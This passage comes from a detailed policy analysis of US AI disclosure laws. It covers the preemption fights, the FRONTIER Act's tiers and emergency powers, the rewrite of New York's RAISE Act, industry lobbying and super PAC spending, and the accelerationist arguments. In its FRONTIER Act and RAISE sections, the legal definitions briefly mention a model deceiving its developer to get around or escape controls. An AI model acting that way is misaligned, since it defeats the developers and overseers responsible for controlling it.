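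That finding probably doesn't hold up. If none of the 12 characteristics mattered, the chance of at least one p-value as low as 0.027 would still be about 28%. Khan and colleagues say they judged significance after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests, up to a maximum of 1. But the other 11 published values run from 0.17 to 0.83, and after such a correction most of them should be 1. The published values therefore look uncorrected, and the correction would raise 0.027 to 0.32, far from significant. This evidence is too weak to justify advising an AI bill's sponsor to look for fewer allies.

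### Committee chairs and a select panel

The study recommends a dedicated AI committee, so that an AI bill would no longer have to pass through several committees with other priorities. House Democrats were considering something similar when they won the majority for 2027. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. They also cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea in November to protect their own jurisdictions.

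These members belong to the same party and want more oversight of AI, but they disagree about who should do it. A committee chair who gives up jurisdiction over AI also gives up hearings, witnesses and influence over a subject voters care about. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer had not said whether he supported one.

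A select panel would speed up legislation only if the House let it approve bills. A panel that could only hold hearings would produce recommendations that the existing committees would still have to act on.

### Attempts to override state law without replacing it

Committee jurisdiction can delay a bill that nobody strongly opposes, and preemption of state law gives people a reason to oppose it. A federal ceiling stops states from requiring more than federal law does, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state rules and lets states go further.

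In the first big test of preemption, the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1, 2025, to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Bullock notes that the moratorium would have replaced those laws with "essentially nothing". The vote shows that preemption had little support by itself, but not how senators would have voted if it had been combined with serious federal duties. House Republican leaders next tried to attach preemption to the annual defense bill and gave up in December 2025.

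President Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11. It set up the Justice Department task force and threatened states' broadband money. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one relies on lawsuits and financial pressure. Within days, Alan Butler, who directs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws or ban state AI regulation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

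On March 20, 2026, the White House called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in a legislative framework. EPIC said the framework offered little protection. On July 1 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the statement, a state AI law can be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme", even though Congress has passed no law saying so. EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law.

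The FTC's theory would apply to a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act, but Colorado had already replaced that act in May, before any court had ruled on the suits against it. The new version is based on notices to consumers, and EPIC said it dropped many safety and testing requirements.

These efforts probably made a legislative deal harder to reach. A company that expects a court or an agency to weaken state laws has less reason to accept federal audits in exchange for preemption. A state legislator who has watched the administration attack state laws for a year has reason to distrust any preemption clause, even a narrow one.

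### How Utah lost its disclosure bill

In Utah, the administration directly opposed HB 286, a disclosure bill sponsored by State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked at Google. The bill would have applied to developers above 10^26 operations and required those with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan. It would have required safety incidents to be reported to a state AI office within 15 days and given whistleblowers a right to sue. A developer would also have needed a child protection plan if its chatbot had a million monthly users and minors could foreseeably reach it.

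On February 12, 2026, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a letter to Kirk Cullimore Jr., the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, calling HB 286 "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast. Because the White House rejected the whole bill rather than a provision such as the reporting deadline or the revenue threshold, Fiefia had no amendment to negotiate.

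Broadband Breakfast writes that the bill died in the state Senate, while Keith writes that Fiefia withdrew it. Both can be true, since a sponsor may withdraw a bill that the other chamber will not take up. Neither reports Fiefia's explanation. The best evidence for the White House's role is the order of events. A state House committee approved the bill without dissent, the administration wrote to the Senate majority leader, and the bill went no further. Broadband Breakfast reasonably concludes that the White House "helped stop" the bill, but this sequence doesn't show that the Senate would otherwise have passed it.

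This does not seem to have hurt Fiefia with Republican voters. He beat a sitting state senator 69.5% to 30.5% in a June primary. He plans to reintroduce the bill in the coming session. He also signed a letter from 203 state lawmakers in 42 states opposing the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. The lawmakers warned that the technology industry would use the provision to get courts to strike down state measures.

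### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The FRONTIER Act offers much more in exchange for preemption than the moratorium did. Its duties increase with the size of the developer, as the text in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out:

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
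| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also publish and follow a safety framework, hire an outside compliance auditor every year, and register with the Commerce Department |
| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over 36 months | Also retain a licensed independent verification organization |

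The spending test covers a company that trains powerful models but earns little, whereas the state laws' $500 million revenue test would put such a company in the lighter category. At least every six months, the verification organizations would also report on whether a developer kept its promises and whether its safeguards are adequate. Illinois's auditors need not report on adequacy.

The bill defines a critical safety incident as theft of or unauthorized access to a model's trained parameters, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

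Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days, which would fill a gap in SB 53. But the Under Secretary could only raise the thresholds for coverage, so a dangerous model trained with too little computation to meet them would still not be covered. The Act also omits the June draft's section on whistleblowers.

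The bill also goes beyond disclosure by letting the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days in most cases. A final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and a person who willfully violates an order can be imprisoned for up to ten years. People who support incident reporting because it leaves companies free to act may well object to this power.

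The FRONTIER Act's emergency section carries risks for companies, but it would also give them some protection. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock describes what can happen without such a procedure. On June 12, 2026, the administration used export controls to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. Under the Act, a developer would get a hearing within weeks, and the government would have to justify its order.

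### How far the preemption clause reaches

The June draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan's office expected the draft to preempt a California law on training data and part of another on watermarks. The office also said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", a word the draft did not distinguish from preemption. But the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* says the draft would not override such laws.

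Bullock thinks courts would have read the clause broadly, because they often look at what a law does rather than what it claims to regulate. The Supreme Court, for example, once rejected a California ban on certain meat sales because the ban in effect regulated how slaughterhouses operated, which federal law already governed. Under that approach, the draft would also have displaced a Texas ban on developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. It might have displaced state rules for children's chatbots too, if companies could comply only by changing how they train a model.

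Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding outside audits, incident reporting, and transparency about catastrophic risk. States could still enforce general laws, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. A state attorney general who opted in would receive the incident reports and could sue for penalties.

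The clause still gives state officials reason to worry. Its word "new" may not protect laws already in force, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of law the clause is aimed at. Section 9(b) also has no expiry date. The June draft had a three-year limit, which Fiefia was still criticizing in December.

Third, the bill's ban on state incident-reporting rules is broader than the federal duty it would create. The federal duty covers four kinds of incident at companies above 10^26 operations. The ban covers state rules on safety incidents involving any AI model, and it protects any company that builds one. For example, the FRONTIER Act would not require a smaller developer to report a failed safeguard, and a state could not require it either unless its rule fell under an exception, such as the one for minors.

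### The arguments over one national rule

The usual argument for a ceiling is that companies operating nationwide cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told the December panel that Keith covered that states might define AI products differently and that small firms might leave states where compliance became too hard. As an example of a real conflict, he cited laws that require age checks while restricting the personal data companies need to do them. Dean W. Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump White House, has drafted a statute that would leave states free to regulate how people use AI but set one national rule for how developers build it. He argues that state rules on training and testing burden startups and open-source projects in particular. Some Democrats also want a national standard. In a statement released by Rep. Obernolte's office,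 the California Democrat Scott Peters praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Some $561 billion of that, or 94%, is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind. It is almost no help in estimating the cost of three similar laws on safety frameworks, which a company can largely satisfy with the same documents.

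Bullock offers a better argument for federal action, which is that states lack the means to run these programs well. Elon Musk's xAI complies with SB 53 by publishing what Bullock calls a "barebones framework", and California has no realistic way to demand more. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, so auditors will compete by being lenient, and the state law gives no agency explicit power to write rules to prevent this. The U.S. Commerce Department has decades of experience writing such rules.

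But this argument does not require Congress to bar stricter state laws, because the Commerce Department could license auditors and set minimum standards while California continued to enforce a stricter law. Congress would need to bar them only if the goal were uniform rules across states.

Defenders of state law argue that a ceiling would freeze policy at its 2026 level while the technology keeps changing. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn a floor into "a federal ceiling". He pointed out that states have acted on technology for two decades while Congress stalled. Bullock is also concerned about timing, because states have found AI laws much easier to pass than Congress has, and a ceiling would block the legislatures most likely to respond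 when the risks become clearer. For this reason he judged the June draft harmful on balance, although he called its safety provisions the best proposed at the federal level.

Another concern is that the Commerce Department could write weak rules under the FRONTIER Act. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally seemed skeptical about AI safety. State attorneys general could still sue under the act, but they would be enforcing standards that the department had set. The ban on state rules might also remain if a court struck down the federal duties, because no clause makes the ban depend on them.

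### Why both versions lose to the status quo

Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said at Saxena's conference in September that large AI developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. A simple model shows how a bill can fail despite that support.

Suppose the technology industry and the defenders of state law can each block a federal bill. Each side scores a bill relative to having state laws alone, which counts as 0. Both give the federal disclosure duties a score of 1, but they differ over the preemption clause. A ceiling removes stricter state rules, which adds 3 to the industry's score and subtracts 3 from the defenders'. A floor subtracts 2 from the industry's score because it adds a federal layer on top of state laws and the industry loses the chance of a ceiling later. It adds 1 to the defenders' score because it protects strict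 state laws from the claim that federal law already displaces them.

| Option | Industry | Defenders of state law |
|---|---|---|
| Federal duties with a ceiling | 1 + 3 = 4 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| State laws alone | 0 | 0 |
| Federal duties with a floor | 1 − 2 = −1 | 1 + 1 = 2 |

Defenders of state AI laws block federal bills that would stop states from setting stricter rules, and the industry blocks federal bills that would set a minimum standard and let states go further. Both sides can truthfully say they support disclosure, but only state laws survive, although they are neither side's first choice.

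Leaving preemption out of the bill doesn't solve the problem, because stricter state laws generally stand unless they conflict with the federal law. For the industry, the result is close to a federal minimum that states can exceed.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what could end the deadlock. The industry would accept a floor if the duties became worth more than 2 to it, and the defenders would accept a ceiling if the duties became worth more than 3 to them. Neither side would have to change its view of the states' proper role. A narrower clause could also work, because the defenders would lose less. Bullock favors "one-to-one preemption", in which Congress replaces state rules on transparency, audits and incidents with strong federal rules on the same subjects. Fiefia's position leaves room for such a deal, since he would let the federal government handle catastrophic risks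 that cross state lines if states kept authority over children's safety, deepfakes and fraud.

There is less evidence for the industry's half of the ranking. CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act in July, but in late November Broadband Breakfast still treated the group's acceptance of a floor as an open question. Schruers said that preemption "for its own sake" is not the aim and that he wants a harmonized national approach. A floor could provide some of that harmonization, because SB 53 and the engrossed Illinois bill accept equivalent federal standards for some duties, so a company might be able to satisfy several authorities with the same work.

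Trahan has now changed her bill's position on state law. On November 19, two weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, she published a new summary that calls for "floor preemption", which would let more protective state laws stand. According to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues, the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors.

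The change meets the defenders' main objection, but someone would have to decide whether a state law is more protective. New York's 72-hour deadline is clearly stricter than California's 15 days. It is harder to rank a state law that requires faster reports but no auditor against a federal law that allows slower reports but requires a strict audit. If courts have to decide, companies may face years of uncertainty about which rules apply.

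The new majority also cannot pass a federal floor by itself. Senate Democrats will hold 56 seats, four short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster, and the president, who would have to sign the bill, has spent a year trying to weaken state AI laws. At the December panel, Butler said he did not expect an AI bill to become law within a year. Fiefia was not confident that a comprehensive bill would pass either, and he intends to try again in Utah.

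## How companies shape, fund and resist disclosure rules

Companies have stronger reasons than voters to fight over a disclosure law, because a few firms pay for it while the benefits go to a public that barely notices them. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a member of a large group gains little from a new policy and gets that benefit even without campaigning for it, so most people leave the work to others. In a small group, each member has more at stake and can tell who isn't contributing.

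Suppose a reporting rule would cost each of five developers $10 million and be worth $5 to each of 20 million people. The public would gain $100 million, twice what the companies would lose. But each company could sensibly spend millions of dollars to stop the rule, while a citizen who spent an hour writing to a legislator would give up more than $5 worth of time.

The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this pattern "entrepreneurial politics" because he thought such policies needed a skilled advocate who could rouse the public, often after a scandal. Even if the advocate succeeds, the industry can keep trying to influence the details after the public loses interest.

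For AI disclosure, the theory predicts that the companies a bill covers will lead the opposition, that the bill will weaken before it becomes law, and that its supporters will have much less money than its opponents. The theory would be less plausible if covered companies backed rules that burdened them, if exempt firms fought hardest, or if supporters outspent opponents.

### Spending on federal lobbyists

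AI developers' lobbying has grown quickly from a low base. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, first registered to lobby in 2023 and spent at least $50,000 in the third quarter of that year, according to Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023). In the same quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $2.11 million, the chipmaker Nvidia $2.15 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to federal filings cited in Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Each sum was a company record. Together they come to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the total at $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting methods. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta alone spent $5.9 million that quarter.

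The number of organizations lobbying on AI stopped growing for a time, and then more joined in early 2026. PYMNTS's *AI Regulations Bring Deluge of Lobbying Efforts to DC* (2025) cites a Financial Times count of more than 500 in the first half of 2025, about as many as a year earlier and almost twice as many as in 2023. Oprysko's *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (2026) found that over 100 newcomers hired lobbyists in the first quarter of 2026, when lobbying firms earned more than $53 million from AI work, up 36% on a year earlier.

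Some 3,570 people, or 26% of federal lobbyists, worked on AI in 2025, according to Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026), which summarizes research by the consumer group Public Citizen. As Olson would expect, 91 of the 100 organizations with the most AI lobbyists in Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* are corporations or their trade groups. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most.

These totals are a poor measure of the pressure on disclosure laws, because companies also lobby on many other subjects. Anthropic's filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists children's online safety, export controls and the cost of electricity for data centers. OpenAI's includes safety oversight, but also antitrust protection for competitors that share information. According to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical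 of the industry, told the Financial Times that companies wanted supportive industrial policy as much as they wanted to deter regulation.

Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) notes that a lobbying filing can name a subject without revealing whether the company supports or opposes a particular provision. Anthropic, one of the biggest spenders among AI developers, has supported several state safety laws. That contradicts Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action and told Infobae that all the money is on the side of no regulation.

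### Two versions of the RAISE Act

New York offers better evidence because the bill that legislators passed and the text that replaced it are both public. Assemblyman Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, gave the leading AI companies two drafts before he introduced it, and some of them responded in detail, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*. The bill originally required developers to hire outside auditors, but an amendment had already removed this requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

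New York's governor can ask for changes to a bill after the legislature passes it. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole text of the state's AI safety bill with a nearly verbatim copy of California's SB 53, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). She and the bill's sponsors then agreed on a version somewhat stronger than California's. The table compares the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which the legislature passed in June, with the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), which replaced it.

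| Subject | Passed in June 2025 | Replacement text |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the main duties | Over $100 million spent on computation to train frontier models | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Count as frontier models if the computation cost over $5 million | No such clause |
| Size of harm | At least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident |
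| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Officials' access to the safety plan | On request, with only the redactions that federal law requires | Published version; company keeps the redacted parts for five years |
| Test results | Company keeps records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests | Company publishes summaries of its risk assessments and their results |
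| Theft of a model | Reportable if it demonstrably raises the risk of critical harm | Reportable if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Power to add reporting duties | None | New state office can add them by regulation |

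The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* calls the loss of the release ban perhaps the most significant change. The ban restricted conduct rather than requiring disclosure. Without it, a company whose own tests reveal an unreasonable risk must publish a summary of the results but can still release the model.

The rewrite also reduced what officials will learn about near misses. The June text would have required a company to report the theft of a frontier model before anyone was hurt, if the theft demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The replacement requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape controls may still be reportable before anyone is hurt, but most other failures are not.

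In other respects the replacement requires more information than the June text did. It adds a report on each new model, regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a statement of who owns the company. Members of the public can also report incidents to the new office. The public therefore gets more routine information about large developers, but officials get less warning of near misses.

The change in coverage helps companies that spend heavily on training before they have much to sell. Transformer gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, a laboratory thought to be training large models without revenue. A source told Lapowsky that dropping the clause on smaller models "let China off the hook", because the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly trains models on the output of larger ones (*New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act into an SB 53 copycat*). But the June text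 applied only to companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so it would have covered DeepSeek only if DeepSeek had spent that much.

### Who asked for the changes

Industry groups first tried to stop the bill. NetChoice and the American Innovators Network lobbied against it in the legislature and lost, then urged Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz backs the American Innovators Network, and Transformer found that the network had signed lobbying contracts worth more than $250,000 in New York that year. The network also spent over $100,000 on digital advertisements against RAISE and other bills. Transformer's *Tech's scared of the RAISE Act* reported that another trade group, the Chamber of Progress, called the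 bill "an eviction notice" for AI startups. However, the bill would not have covered a startup until it had spent $100 million on computation.

By December, industry lobbyists had changed their request and argued that New York should follow California so that companies would face uniform rules, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Dayen reported in The American Prospect that the trade group Tech:NYC had publicly asked for a bill closer to California's. Tech:NYC and the investor Ron Conway, who had opposed RAISE for months, had also recently held fundraisers for Hochul. The bill's supporters were raising money for her too, and Lapowsky reports that a fundraiser held by Bores brought in $250,000. Hochul's spokesperson said donations had no effect on her decisions.

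The best evidence of industry influence is the match between what Tech:NYC requested and what Hochul proposed, but it doesn't show what she would have signed without the lobbying. Lapowsky's sources said Tech:NYC preferred parts of the original RAISE Act to SB 53, so the governor's proposal went further than the group had asked. Hochul had also blocked earlier attempts to restrict AI (Bloomberg Law, *Venture Capitalists Lead Lobbying Against State AI Safety Bills*, 2025), and she may have wanted a milder law anyway. President Trump was about to sign his order against state AI laws, which gave her another reason to choose a text that a large state had already enacted.

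The companies that wanted a veto didn't get one, and the sponsors regained some of what they had lost. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) lists the 72-hour deadline (which Hochul had proposed extending to 15 days), the requirement to describe safety measures in detail, and the new office. But Hochul's opening offer used California's wording, which already included concessions to companies. San Francisco Public Press reports that SB 53's author, Scott Wiener, had softened the California bill after technology lobbyists complained.

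### Super PACs and the Bores campaign

Companies and their investors can also try to change who writes the laws. In the 2026 elections they gave heavily to super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* puts the funding of the largest, Leading the Future, at $125 million. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta set aside $65 million to elect state officials friendly to AI, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

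Leading the Future says it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026, *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud*). Its main target was Bores, who was running for a House seat in Manhattan. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that he was the only candidate the group had opposed by June and that it spent more than $8 million against him. Some of the group's advertisements attacked his past job at the data company Palantir.

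Groups that favor stronger AI safety rules spent more than $19 million to support Bores, over twice as much as Leading the Future spent to defeat him. More than $13 million of this came from a super PAC in the Public First network. Transformer reports that Anthropic funds the network indirectly and that the company's donations can't be used to influence elections, so it is unclear how much of Anthropic's money, if any, went toward supporting Bores.

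Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher on June 23, 2026, by about 35% to 39% with most votes counted. It is hard to say how much AI money affected the result. Lasher had worked for both Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and both endorsed him. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, put at least $10 million behind Lasher's campaign, more than Leading the Future spent. Bores's odds of winning on the prediction market Kalshi rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race in November 2025 to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him favorable press coverage and allies with money, so the spending against him may have helped him.

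Polls taken during the campaign don't settle the matter either. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reported that in March, Public First's poll had Bores in the lead with 20%, while Leading the Future's had him at 11%, behind two rivals. Each group had an interest in showing that its advertisements worked.

Leading the Future may have opposed Bores mainly to deter other politicians. Transformer compares this strategy to that of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that spent more than $40 million opposing Senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Such a campaign can succeed by discouraging legislators from sponsoring bills, and nobody can count the bills they decided not to write. Illinois's governor still signed a stronger law the month after Bores's defeat. Lasher said in his victory speech that he wouldn't take his cues from either AI company on protecting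 jobs, children or the environment.

Bores's financial backers included wealthy people with large stakes of their own, among them the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen, an Anthropic investor. This fits poorly with the simplest version of Olson's theory, in which supporters of a disclosure law are scattered and poor. The race looked more like what Wilson called "interest-group politics", in which small groups on both sides have a lot to gain or lose. It may also have been unusual, since few state legislators can expect $19 million from allies when an industry attacks them.

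### Different interests within the industry

The fiercest public opposition to RAISE came from investors and trade groups, even though the bill's costs would have fallen on a few developers. Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds early-stage startups, backed the campaign for a veto. Most young companies would have been exempt, but both investors own shares in many startups, some of which may grow large enough to be covered by such a law. The investors may also expect a narrow law to lead to a wider one.

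That concern about later laws would explain why they fought a bill that looked cheap to comply with. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the 2025 text, argues that the bill was written to avoid imposing substantial costs. Matt Perault and Jai Ramaswamy of Andreessen Horowitz disagree. In *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (2025), they contend that bills like those in New York and California require complex and costly procedures, and that the burden on companies in other states far outweighs the local benefits.

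Frontier developers, by contrast, already publish much of what the state laws require, so another similar law adds little work for them. Still, Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025) reports that Alphabet and Meta concentrated their New York lobbying on bills like RAISE. Companies can also oppose a bill through a trade association without putting their own names to it, which makes any one company's views harder to establish. CCIA and similar groups represent many kinds of technology firm and mostly argue for a single federal rule.

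Smaller firms disagreed about RAISE. Transformer lists startups and investors among its supporters, while the American Innovators Network ran ads saying it would hurt startups. Companies with little money and no legal staff have good reason to fear a broad AI law, but they had much less reason to fear RAISE, and the final version's revenue test exempts them from most of its duties.

### Why some developers support state laws

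In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to preempt state AI laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). By May 2026, with Congress deadlocked, it was instead lobbying states to pass safety laws similar to one another. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called this "reverse federalism". *The next phase of OpenAI's political strategy* (Bordelon, 2026) quotes him as wanting big states to "mirror each other" and so create a national standard in practice.

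OpenAI and Anthropic took part in negotiations over Illinois's law. Rebecca Kern, a reporter at The Capitol Forum, told Broadband Breakfast that the two companies had also helped shape New York's law, and that federal bills based on these laws would therefore meet less resistance. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois approach, including its compulsory audits. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Politico that he was pleasantly surprised.

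In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. It also endorsed four California bills, including the two on auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, according to Forkast (2026). The endorsements are weaker evidence than the call for national rules that OpenAI's position has changed. The bills were already awaiting Newsom's decision, so its public support came too late to affect their text, and SB 813 leaves audits voluntary.

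Anthropic has supported stronger bills over time. Terms.Law (2026) reports that the company was the only major AI laboratory to endorse SB 53 in 2025. It then backed bills in New York and Illinois and supported a proposal in Massachusetts that would require leading developers to hire independent evaluators of catastrophic risk.

One explanation is that these companies sincerely agree with the laws. A company that did would support duties that cost it money, and both developers accepted annual audits in Illinois. Anthropic's record fits this explanation better because it has repeatedly backed rules stricter than those it already faced. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to support such rules. It presents itself as a careful developer, and a law that requires testing and disclosure makes its competitors pay for some of the same care.

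OpenAI's record is more mixed. While the company was supporting state laws, its president, Greg Brockman, was funding the super PAC that attacked the sponsor of one of them. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't establish the company's position, but they make it harder to infer a sincere commitment from OpenAI's endorsements alone.

A wish for uniform rules explains OpenAI's behavior better, and the company gives this explanation itself. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the laws in California, New York and Illinois as steps towards a common baseline. Preemption and matching state laws are both ways to get uniform rules, so the change since 2025 looks less dramatic. The Illinois audits fit this explanation less well because they made the three laws less alike. OpenAI may have expected other states to copy the audits,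 or decided to accept them to get the rest of the template.

Some companies may instead want to settle on weak rules before stronger ones arrive. If a developer expects public concern about AI to grow, it has reason to accept a mild law now and argue later that legislators have already dealt with the problem. Bores said that some in the industry were trying to treat SB 53 as the limit for AI safety laws, and Hochul's first proposal would have largely made it the limit in New York. Developers who cared only about keeping that limit would be expected to fight the Illinois audits, which OpenAI and Anthropic accepted. But those audits check whether a company keeps promises it wrote for itself, so accepting them did not require either company to give up control over the standards.

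This last possibility is close to what economists call regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the industry it was meant to control. George Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms often seek regulation because it keeps out competitors. The state AI laws don't fit Stigler's version well, because their heaviest duties fall on the largest developers and the rewrite of RAISE relieved some potential rivals of those duties.

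New York's new office will charge large developers for the cost of running it. These fees give the companies little leverage, because they cannot withhold the money without a penalty. Capture is more likely to come later, when the office uses its power to write detailed rules, because the companies' lawyers will probably read every draft and few people outside the industry are likely to.

Companies' positions on Gounardes's pending bill, which would require the office to set minimum standards for safety frameworks, will help show which of these motives they have. A developer that wants stronger safety rules should support the bill even if no other state follows. One that mainly wants uniform rules would prefer to wait for California or Congress, and one that wants to keep the present rules weak would oppose minimum standards wherever legislators proposed them.

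## How the accelerationist and precautionary camps make shared measures contested

Commercial interest explains much of the resistance to disclosure laws, but some of the people who argue over them have no money at stake. They disagree about what AI will do and how far governments should go to control it. Accelerationists think faster AI development is beneficial or strategically necessary, and that most AI-specific regulation slows it. The precautionary camp thinks severe risks justify binding limits before anyone has proved harm. The two camps fight even over incident reports and audits, which restrict very little, because both care about what a disclosure law might lead to or replace, as well as what it would reveal.

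### The accelerationist case

Accelerationists start from the benefits that would be lost through delay. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths the technology could have prevented. The manifesto lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" under the heading "The Enemy", as Arnold and Toner (2024) noted in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*. People who want stricter rules can feel the same urgency. One of them, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, recalls in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

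Accelerationists also fear losing ground to China. David Sacks, President Trump's AI and crypto czar until March 2026, made this case in August against a proposed industry body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state motor vehicle offices known for their queues. He argued that new aircraft and drugs wait years for approval and that "China's gonna win if we do this", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). President Trump also sees AI mainly as a contest with China, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

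The third complaint is that the feared harms are speculative. In May 2025 Sacks called mass unemployment and uncontrollable superintelligence "legitimate things to worry about", but said people were exaggerating them far beyond the evidence. In September 2026 he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), "I think this is becoming a panic."

Some accelerationists worry more about the regulator than about the cost of complying. In November 2026 Sacks predicted that Democrats would create a federal AI department, require its approval for every frontier model, and use that power to suppress dissenting opinions. He expected this to produce "a surveillance and censorship state" (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats' Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet*, 2026).

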